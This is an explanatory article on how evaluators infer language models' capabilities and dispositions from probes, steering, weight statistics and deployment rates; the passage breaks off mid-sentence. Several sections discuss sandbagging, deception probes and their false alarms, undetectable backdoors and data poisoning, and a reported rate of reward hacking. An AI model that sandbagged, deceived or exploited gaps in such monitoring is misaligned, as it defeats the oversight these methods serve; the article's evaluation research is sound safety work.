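# Inferring AI capabilities and dispositions from internal measurements and deployment conditions

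## Capabilities, dispositions and the measurements used to infer them

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers set by training it on text. They don't program its abilities by hand, so no specification lists them. Developers, government institutes and outside auditors learn what a model can do mostly by giving it tasks and scoring its answers. Researchers also try to infer a model's capabilities (what it could do) and dispositions (how it tends to behave) from the numbers inside it.

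Suppose an evaluator has a copy of a model that solved 12% of a set of hacking tasks and refused nearly every request for help with weapons. From these results, she has to infer what the model could do for a user with better tools and more patience, and what it would do across millions of conversations unlike her tests. The 12% might be the limit of the model's skill, or it might result from a poorly written prompt, training that taught the model to decline, or deliberate underperformance. More testing can settle some of this, but nobody can responsibly test whether a model could help create a new pathogen by letting someone create one.

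### When a model counts as able

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define a model as having a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. A model counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at the task, which doesn't imply that it has a will. To have the capability, there must be some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and sampling settings, under which the model reliably succeeds across the task's questions when it tries.

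Harding and Sharadin keep the clause about trying because success can be a coincidence. Without it, a model would count as capable of anything it reliably does under some conditions. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is right, but it is no evidence that the model can do arithmetic. Evaluators often face the same problem with memorised test answers.

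The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test to tell attempts from accidents. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters, such as from 23 to 24, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter, such as from "+" to "the sum of". An evaluator discards every output that fails this test and judges the model on the rest. If very few outputs remain, there is little evidence for a verdict, and for such cases Harding and Sharadin suggest criteria that apply to the model's internal states. They also concede that behaviour can never fully settle which explanation is best, so some capability claims may require looking inside the model and intervening on what it represents.

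A known problem for the account is a hypothetical model whose safety training is so thorough that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin accept the problem and propose requiring that some action leading to the result be practically available to the model, measured by how probable the relevant outputs are. The problem matters less to an evaluator than it may seem, because she can show only that a limited number of prompts failed, say a thousand, which falls well short of showing that every prompt would fail.

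"Reliably" also needs a number. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses a much looser standard, on which a model is capable of answering a question if a correct answer lies anywhere within the responses it can generate. In practice this means a single-attempt success rate p above a small threshold, typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

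1 − (1 − p)^k,

so a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding somewhere in 100 attempts. Which standard is right depends on the use. An attacker who can check automatically whether an exploit works needs only one success. A patient who asks one medical question needs the first answer to be right.

A model that fails every attempt at a task may still be able to do it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calculates that when a model fails all of 128 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is still about 3/128, or 2.3%. A model with that success rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 128 attempts.

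The same average pass rate can reflect either lost capabilities or reduced reliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) constructs a toy model that attempts each of ten tasks four times. At baseline, it solves nine tasks on every attempt and never solves the tenth. If its pass rate falls to 60%, or 24 successes in 40 attempts, it may have lost the ability to do three of those nine tasks while still solving the other six every time. Or it may still be able to do all nine, but solve each on only some of its four attempts.

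### The model and what surrounds it

A model always runs with other software, which cuts the user's text into pieces, selects the output from the model's scores, and may add instructions, tools, memory or filters. Engineers call the part that supplies prompts, tools, memory and limits a harness. Harding and Sharadin treat only the core function, meaning the architecture and trained numbers, as the model, and count everything else as background conditions. They admit that this is largely a convention, since it would make sense to treat a piece of software as part of the model if evaluators held it fixed in every test.

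A claim that a model can do X is incomplete unless it states which system was tested and under what conditions. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to identify the system by its version and, where possible, its parameters. They also ask them to report the form of access, the settings, the tools, the token or query budget and, where relevant, the hardware.

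Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that the disposition to perform tasks belongs to an agent together with its context, not to the agent itself. They compare the two to a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket. The whole circuit has a disposition to light bulbs, but no single part does, and removing any part leaves the bulb dark. Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities*, take nearly the opposite view. They hold that a disposition depends on the internal make-up of the thing that has it, and that the thing can lose the disposition only by changing physically. Salt, for example, loses its solubility only if its lattice changes.

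If Barack and Jaegle are right, no examination of a model's insides could establish a capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) draws a distinction that makes this claim much less troubling. Narrow abilities depend only on internal constitution, while wide abilities also depend on surroundings. Two copies of the same model therefore have the same narrow abilities, but their wide abilities differ if only one copy has a web browser and a code interpreter. Internal measurements can bear directly only on narrow abilities, whereas most questions about deployment concern wide ones.

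### Dispositions, and how they stay hidden

A disposition is how a system tends to behave across a stated range of situations. The standard example is fragility. A fragile glass does not break when struck if it is packed carefully in a box. On the usual view, the glass is as fragile as before, and the packing masks its fragility by blocking the process that leads from the blow to the breakage. *Dispositions* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews cases like this, which challenge the obvious analysis that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

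Harding and Sharadin apply the same idea to content filters, the separate programs that screen what a model produces. A perfect filter would prevent the combined system from ever delivering harmful text, but the underlying model would keep its general ability to write it. Anyone who obtained the model without the filter could use that ability.

A disposition can also go away. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), mentions glass-blowers who anneal a newly made joint to make it less fragile. Packing protects a glass without making it less fragile, but a moderate blow breaks neither a packed glass nor an annealed one, so the two look alike from outside. Safety training raises a similar question about whether a model has lost a capability or just uses it less. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer, and the adjusted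 model refuses many requests that the original would have met. Harding and Sharadin think the capability mostly remains, because the training changes the model little compared with what came before, a small amount of further training easily undoes it, and suitably worded prompts get round it. On their reading, the model tries less often but is as likely as before to succeed when it tries.

The encyclopedia also describes interference from mimicry and "finks". A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it mimics fragility if someone who hates the sound of styrofoam tears it apart whenever something strikes it. A model reciting memorised test answers mimics a capability in much the same way. A fink adds or removes a disposition at the moment of testing, as when a mechanism makes a live wire dead just before a conductor touches it. A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it answers, so tests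 do not remove what the weights support. A service that switched to a weaker model on detecting a dangerous question would come close to being a fink.

Philosophers disagree about what these cases prove. Some say the packed glass has lost the disposition to break when struck, and has only the disposition to break when struck without packing. Ryan Wasserman and David Manley avoid the dispute by proposing that a thing has a disposition if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This account suits AI evaluation, where results are rates, and it allows one model to be more disposed to deceive than another. The standard objection is that nobody knows how to weigh the cases against each other. It applies equally to test suites, because if a model lies in 2% of an evaluator's scenarios, that rate depends on which scenarios she chose.

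A capability is a kind of disposition. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) describes the view that an ability is a disposition to succeed when trying, though it finds that this view inherits some of the problems of the older conditional analysis. When evaluating a capability, an evaluator assumes that the model tries and asks whether it succeeds, whereas for other dispositions she often wants to know how frequently it tries. A model might write working malware in 80% of its attempts but attempt it for only one request in 10,000, so a safety report that gave only one of those figures would be misleading.

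### Inside the network

Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they are the same for every user and question. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes while processing a particular input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads them, computes an update from the token's own vector and those of other tokens, and adds the update to what was already there:

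new vector = old vector + update.

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Later layers work from what earlier layers have added to it, so the stream is a natural place to take measurements. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software uses those scores to pick the next token.

The commonest instrument is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. For an activation vector h it computes

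score = w·h + b,

where w is a list of coefficients, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot means multiply the matching entries and add up the products. With only two activations, h = (1.0, 0.4), and with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the score is 2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1. A positive score might count as "deceptive" and a negative one as "honest", although users can set the cut-off elsewhere.

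To train such a probe, researchers collect examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers. They run the model on each example, record h at a chosen layer and token, and fit w and b so that the scores separate the two groups, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. They must test the probe on examples they didn't use to fit it, because a linear rule in 4,096 dimensions can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if the labels are random. The test should also include examples that differ in kind from the training data. For instance, if all the deceptive answers in the training data were long, the probe may have learned to detect length instead of deception.

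Researchers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three deceptive answers score 2.1, 1.1 and 0.3, and three honest ones score 0.6, −0.2 and −1.0. The deceptive answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. AUROC needs no cut-off and does not depend on how common deception is, which makes it convenient for comparing probes. It can mislead anyone who wants to use a probe to flag deception, because that requires a cut-off, and the share of flagged answers that are actually deceptive depends on how common deception is.

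### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

If a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and falsely flags 1% of honest ones, most of its alarms would be false when only 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so about 9% of its 1,094 alarms would be correct.

Most of the probe's alarms are false because honest answers outnumber deceptive ones so heavily that even a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than correct ones. For even half of its alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,000. The probe still separates the two groups well. On a test set in which half the answers were deceptive, 99% of its alarms would be correct, and its AUROC would be above 0.99 if the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width.

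Such a probe can still be useful as a filter. Reviewers who read the 1,094 flagged answers would see about 1% of the traffic and find 95 of the 100 deceptions. But a single flag is weak evidence about whether that answer is deceptive or about the model's character.

### Changing activations, and other tools

A probe observes. Steering intervenes: researchers add a vector v to the activations while the model runs,

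h′ = h + αv,

with α setting the strength, and watch how the behaviour changes. They often obtain v by subtracting the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another, for instance honest minus deceptive. They can also remove a direction, by subtracting from h whatever part of it lies along v. A change in behaviour shows that the intervention had an effect. It does not follow that the model ordinarily relies on that direction, since a strong enough push in almost any direction disrupts the output, and careful experiments therefore compare v with random vectors of the same size.

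Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without first choosing what to look for, as they must with a probe. The autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a small number of entries in a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to interpret each entry, or feature, from the texts that activate it. Sparse autoencoders are one kind of activation-reading tool; these tools turn activations into descriptions that people can read.

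All of these methods need cases where the right answer is known. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour, such as keeping a secret, and check whether a method detects it. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full performance through prompting, further training or better tools. Sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on an evaluation, makes this harder.

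### Four claims that need separate evidence

When researchers report a finding from a model's internals about its grasp of security flaws in code, they might mean any of the following.

1. The information is present: the activations differ between flawed and sound code in a way that a probe can pick up on new examples.
2. The model uses the information: altering it inside the network changes what the model goes on to compute or write.
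3. The outputs express it: when someone asks, the model reports the flaw.
4. The behaviour will occur in deployment: working as a coding agent inside a company, the model will report such flaws, or exploit them.

A model can represent information without using it, use it without reporting it, or report it in a test but not in deployment. A network's later layers may not use information that it carries, so a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses what the probe decodes. A model could also recognise a flaw and write code that avoids it without mentioning it, or call the flawed code safe because its training rewarded agreeing with the user. A model that names every flaw in a simple test may still miss flaws in a repository of a thousand files, with a different prompt and a limited budget.

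Probes provide evidence about whether information is present in a network. Steering and other interventions provide evidence about whether the network uses that information, and ordinary tests about whether it shows up in the network's behavior, provided the elicitation was good. Claims about behavior in deployment need more evidence than any of these methods provides, because the outcome also depends on tools, filters, instructions and users outside the network.

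## What theory says can be read from a network's internals

The best argument for measuring a model's internals is that they determine its behavior. For any given input, the weights, the code that runs them and the sampling settings fix the probability of every response. Sampling adds randomness, but Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the random numbers come either from a seeded generator or from the software around the model, and someone with full access can observe both. An evaluator with that access therefore has the information that determines whether the model would betray its user on a given input.

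An evaluator can't run a model on every input. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different 20-token prompts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So she has to measure the model on a few thousand inputs, or measure the weights themselves (which engineers can rescale without changing the function), and infer how the model behaves on other inputs.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

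Suppose a probe reads a model's activations and predicts, with 95% accuracy on new examples, whether a piece of code has a security flaw. The text of the code also contains everything needed to find the flaws, so someone could train a powerful enough classifier on the text alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The probe's accuracy may therefore reflect what the probe learned, and be weak evidence that the model has worked out where the flaws are.

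Their remedy is a control task. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as an adverb throughout. Grammar is no help with random tags, and a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang then define

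selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network could learn almost any labelling of the words, including a meaningless one, so its 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo had sorted words by grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the network's accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%, but lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

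Other researchers dispute the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task makes "love" either always a noun or always a verb, so the task is fairly trivial and unlike language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the paper's own prompting-based method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the representation contributes nothing when labels are random. A vector that preserves the word's identity contributes a great deal. Selectivity therefore seems more useful for detecting a probe that can memorise anything than for ranking different kinds of methods.

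Control tasks also suit properties of single words. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) finds it less clear how to build them for whole sentences, which matters for safety work because deception is a property of a whole answer in its context. Researchers can still build a control around a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early activations work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must detect something besides position.

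### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the property. Researchers fit the probe after training and freezing the model, so, as Belinkov observes, the probe's score has no connection to the model's own task. He describes an experiment with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy in which they trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example, so tracking it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

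A more direct test is to erase the property and see whether behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, an older model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from every activation vector, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered vectors and, for comparison, from vectors with the same number of random directions removed.

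| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | After erasing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Type of named entity | 93.53% | 94.00% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34% | 94.12% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.00% | 94.12% | 7.05% | 12.31% |

The probe detects phrase starts far more accurately than guessing, which is right 59% of the time, yet erasing this information does not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Erasing part of speech reduces that accuracy by 32 points, compared with fewer than 5 for erasing random directions. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much erasure would reduce BERT's accuracy, although six is a small number from which to estimate a correlation.

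The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The procedure removed 738 directions from vectors with only 768 entries to erase grammatical relations, and removing that many at random wrecked the model almost as thoroughly. The comparison can therefore hardly separate the effect of losing grammar from that of losing nearly all the information in the vectors, though Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations among the properties that matter for word prediction.

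The finding about phrase starts has limits too. The erasure acted only on the vectors that feed BERT's final word-prediction step, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can find. In these runs, BERT could see the word it was predicting, which is why its accuracy was so high. With the word hidden, accuracy started at 57.71%, and erasing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for erasing random directions. So a property can go unused at one stage of the network, or in one way of running it, and matter slightly in another.

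Some probes do find information that a model uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations, which improved the model's performance on examples designed to test agreement. An evaluator can't tell from a deception probe's accuracy whether the model uses what the probe found. To test that, she has to intervene on the direction the probe found and include a random control.

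### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find

To use probing or erasure, an evaluator must know what she is looking for and have examples of it. A dishonest developer could try to deny her both by planting a backdoor, a hidden condition that makes an otherwise normal model do what the developer wants. Inputs that meet the condition are called triggers.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for certain networks, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even given all the weights and the training data. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, including lattice problems like those used in newer encryption schemes. The theorem is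 consistent with the argument that weights determine behaviour, because the evidence of the backdoor is in the weights and unlimited computation would find it.

The theorem covers a narrow class of networks. One version applies to random Fourier features, a method that fits a simple model on top of randomly chosen features, and another to networks with a single hidden layer of random units. A separate result covers any model, but only against a detector who can query it without seeing the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether anyone could backdoor other popular training algorithms in the same way, so the question remains open for ordinary transformers, which have many layers that all change during training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deep networks with a frozen random first layer and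 describes other researchers' constructions for language models as far from practical.

Most research on backdoors in language models concerns a cruder attack, in which the attacker slips mislabelled examples into the training data. Kaneko shows that this attack can't produce cryptographic hardness if the hidden condition enters training only through the labels. If a model can learn the condition from labelled examples, a defender who has as many examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and reconstruct it. If the condition is too hard for any efficient defender to learn, the model won't learn it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

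This offers defenders limited reassurance because they need labelled triggers to begin with, and access to the weights doesn't supply them. Kaneko's result also concerns reconstructing a condition, which is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

An easier task might be to check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who sees the whole model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the backdoor trigger. The paper requires the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger, since otherwise defence is impossible. The defender can then succeed efficiently for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently but, under cryptographic assumptions, not for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. An attacker who only poisons data is limited to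 functions that training can learn, while one who writes the weights directly can use the larger class.

These results show that no efficient inspection can guarantee that an arbitrary network from an untrusted supplier is free of hidden behaviour. But they cover only the worst case, and they give no estimate of how often audits of ordinary trained transformers fail.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

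An evaluator may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on some inputs. Instead of asking it for 23 + 34, the user picks a random number, say 50, and asks for 23 + 50 and 34 − 50. She then asks it to add the results, 73 and −16, which gives 57. She repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, without ever learning whether anything was wrong. If the program is right on most inputs, the majority answer is almost certainly right, even if the program always fails on 23 + 34 itself.

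The method works because addition lets a user spread one question over random ones and reassemble the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of it for tasks where the correct labels lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The proofs depend on this structure in the task and don't assume that the model is honest. Goldwasser and colleagues call the work preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day help real systems. Requests to debug a program or summarise a contract have no obvious counterpart to this addition and subtraction.

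Further training is the more familiar way to try to remove backdoors from a language model, but it has no such guarantee. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors showed that some backdoors survive further gradient descent, the standard training method. Even if removal succeeds, the evaluator still doesn't know what the original model would have done, which is a problem if the goal was to decide whether to trust its developer.

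### Why weights alone do not give a rate

Suppose an evaluator could overcome all of this and read off exactly how a model would respond to any input. She still couldn't say how often a behaviour B will occur, because that depends on which inputs arrive:

P(B) = Σ P(c) × P(B | c), summed over all contexts c.

A context is everything the model receives before it responds, including instructions, earlier conversation and tool outputs. The weights and sampling settings determine P(B | c), the probability of behaviour B in context c. Users, operators and attackers determine P(c), the share of traffic with that context.

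Two hypothetical rival models, A and B, sometimes claim to have run a test they never ran.

| Context | Share of test suite | Share of deployment | Model A's rate | Model B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday request | 20% | 98.9% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Coding task with a broken tool | 30% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Prompt written to provoke the fault | 50% | 0.1% | 30% | 10% |

On the test suite, model A's overall rate is

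0.2 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.156, or 15.6%.

In deployment it is

0.989 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0006, or 0.06%.

With the same weights, model A's rate on the test suite is about 260 times its rate in deployment. The ranking of the two models also reverses. Model B's rate is 5.3% on the test suite, about a third of model A's, but 0.12% in deployment, about twice model A's, because model B is worse at the everyday requests that make up nearly all the traffic. Model A's deployment rate is also unstable. If provocative prompts rose from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic, it would increase by half with no change to the model.

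Developers can estimate P(c) from past traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took de-identified ChatGPT conversations from earlier OpenAI models, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. Only for categories of disallowed content, such as sexual material, does OpenAI also have test prompts chosen because they had provoked failures before. On those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the test prompts 54%. The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many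 rates hardly moved.

The simulation's worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulated conversations were realistic, but Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools responded, and much less to changes in what users asked.

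P(B | c) can be hard to estimate even for one fixed context. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When they used a standard method to pick the model's single most likely response, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer, but 74.0% got at least one in 10,000 samples. Harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the probability for one phrasing doesn't reliably predict the probability for others.

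Access to the internals helps here. Angell and colleagues steer the model's activations to make harmful answers common, sample from the steered model, and correct for the steering:

estimate = average of h(x) × p(x | c) / q(x | c).

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q is the steered model's. In the idealised case where steering makes every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely, each one counts as 1/5,000, so 250 harmful answers in 500 samples would imply an original rate of 1 in 10,000. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

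Simulated traffic can also miss rare events, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes. If a behaviour never appears in 100,000 simulated conversations, its rate could still be about 3 in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 cases in a billion conversations. A backdoor is even harder to catch this way because its triggers make up almost none of the past traffic, even though P(B | c) may be close to 1 for them. Their share rises only when someone who knows them starts using them.

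## Predicting a network's quality from its weights alone

An evaluator sometimes has little more than a network's weights. She may lack the developer's training and test data, or not want to run a model she doesn't trust. Several research groups have studied whether statistics of the weights can show how well a network performs. This is theoretically possible because ordinary training may leave recognisable patterns in the weights, even though someone could build a network without them.

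In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained 30,000 very small image classifiers on each of four datasets, 120,000 in all. They then trained a second program to predict each classifier's accuracy from its weights. One version of this program used just 56 numbers per classifier: seven summary statistics for the weights and seven for the biases (constants that a layer adds) in each of four layers. Simple statistics like these gave an R² above 0.98, meaning that the predictions accounted for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy.

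All 120,000 networks had the same design, with three convolutional layers of 16 units each and 4,970 parameters, and all sorted single-channel images into ten classes. The predictor therefore had thousands of examples of good and bad weights for that design. Unterthiner and colleagues also found that their predictors could rank networks that had other architectures or were trained on datasets the predictors hadn't seen, so the patterns aren't entirely specific to one setting. But doing the same with large language models would require a large collection of them with known accuracies.

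Even with an R² of 0.98, prediction errors can also be large when the networks vary widely in accuracy. If their accuracies had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the typical prediction error would be 20 × √0.02, or 2.8 points. Predictions that precise can separate a failed training run from a successful one, but not two good models that differ by a point.

### Heavy-tailed spectra

A different approach looks for one property that well-trained layers should share, so it needs no collection of networks to learn from. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, start from the weight matrix W of a layer and compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Each eigenvalue λ is the square of the factor by which the layer stretches inputs along one direction. In a large matrix of random starting weights, the eigenvalues bunch together in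 a limited range. After training, the layer stretches a few directions much more than the rest, and the histogram of eigenvalues (the spectrum) develops a long tail. Martin and colleagues fit a power law to this tail:

density of eigenvalues at λ ∝ λ^(−α).

The exponent α describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. When λ doubles, the density falls by a factor of 4 if α is 2, and by a factor of 64 if α is 6, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. According to heavy-tailed self-regularisation, the theory behind the method, training on real data creates correlations in the weights at many scales, and a smaller α should go with a better model. Martin and colleagues expect values between 2 and 4 in well-trained networks and suspect a poor fit when α is far above 6. Slides from Calculation Consulting, Martin's company, give a range of 2 to 6 for well-trained layers.

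Martin and colleagues prefer a weighted version for ranking models that are all fairly good. It averages α × log λ_max over the layers, where λ_max is a layer's largest eigenvalue. They computed it for hundreds of public models and compared it with accuracies that others had reported. The R² values for four series of image classifiers were as follows.

| Series | Models | Log of largest eigenvalue alone | Weighted α |
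|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Three of the four series are tiny, and the models within each series differ mainly in depth. The VGG models, for instance, have 11 to 19 layers, and the deeper ones tend to be more accurate, so any quantity that changes steadily with depth would correlate with accuracy. The largest eigenvalue alone does slightly better in two of the series. The ResNet-1K series provides the most useful evidence for α because it includes 19 models and the weighted version clearly performs better. Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing models with very different architectures.

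GPT and GPT2-small, two early OpenAI language models, have the same design and number of layers, but OpenAI trained GPT2-small on more and better data. Lower values of weighted α are meant to indicate a better model, yet GPT scored 7.01 and GPT2-small 9.62. The other three metrics also ranked the worse model higher. Martin and colleagues attribute this to many of GPT's layers having unusually small largest eigenvalues. Unweighted α was very large in many of GPT's layers, as their theory predicts for a poorly trained model. Unweighted α therefore points to the right model, but an evaluator would need to know which version of the metric to trust, and Martin and colleagues already knew which model was worse.

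Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) ran a broader comparison of 28 metrics in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*. They trained 360 translation models, varying the amount of data, model size and settings, and added 51 public language models from eight families. Metrics based on the shape of the spectrum, such as α, generally tracked test error better than metrics based on the size of the weights.

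Yang and colleagues also explain that many older metrics are little use for choosing a model because they predict the generalisation gap (test error minus training error) rather than test error itself. A model with 2% training error and 10% test error has a larger gap than one with 20% and 22%, but makes less than half as many mistakes on new data. In the experiments, metrics that ranked models well by gap often ranked them wrongly by test error. Yang and colleagues don't expect any metric computed without data to work for every kind of model, and they found that many spectra don't follow a power law closely enough for α to be reliable.

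### A score from the final layer

Much of this work was empirical, which left open why the shape of a spectrum should have anything to do with accuracy. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) offer a statistical derivation in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. They split a network into its final layer and the features that all the earlier layers compute. They then consider the probability of the training answers given those features, averaged over all possible final layers. This is the marginal likelihood, and its negative logarithm is the Bayes free energy. A lower free energy means better features.

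Normally this calculation needs the training data. Wilson and colleagues show that under certain assumptions the final-layer weights W are enough:

F = (λ/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/λ).

Here m is the number of outputs and λ sets how strongly the calculation favours small weights (it is not an eigenvalue). Tr(WᵀW) is the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and log det(WᵀW) is the sum of their logarithms.

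The derivation assumes that training minimises squared error, that the final layer reproduces every training answer exactly, and that it does so with the smallest possible weights. The models being compared must also share a training dataset, or the terms that Wilson and colleagues drop would not cancel. Large language models break several of these assumptions, since they don't reproduce their training text exactly and they minimise a different measure of error. They also usually have more possible output tokens than features, so they need a second version of the formula. Wilson and colleagues note that this version isn't strictly valid for comparing models with different numbers of features, but they use it that way and find that it still correlates with accuracy.

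The rank correlation between F and accuracy was −0.71 across a large set of public image classifiers, −0.66 for six Pythia language models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models (2 to 397 billion). The negative sign is expected, because F should fall as accuracy rises. But with only six models in each language model family, a correlation at least this negative would occur about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen3.5 even if F were unrelated to accuracy. Larger models in a family also tend to score higher, so an evaluator might predict accuracy just as well by counting parameters. Wilson and colleagues found no correlation for vision transformers or for image models that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) before the final layer.

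Wilson and colleagues report much higher correlations, between 0.93 and 0.99, when they follow single models through training and compare F with test error. However, these results depend on test data, because they set λ for each model from its weights at the point in training where test error was lowest. Someone with only the weights would not know which point to choose. In the vision models, setting λ afresh at each stage instead gave poor correlations.

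For comparisons between finished vision models, they set λ to the value that minimises F. The score then depends only on how uneven the eigenvalues are:

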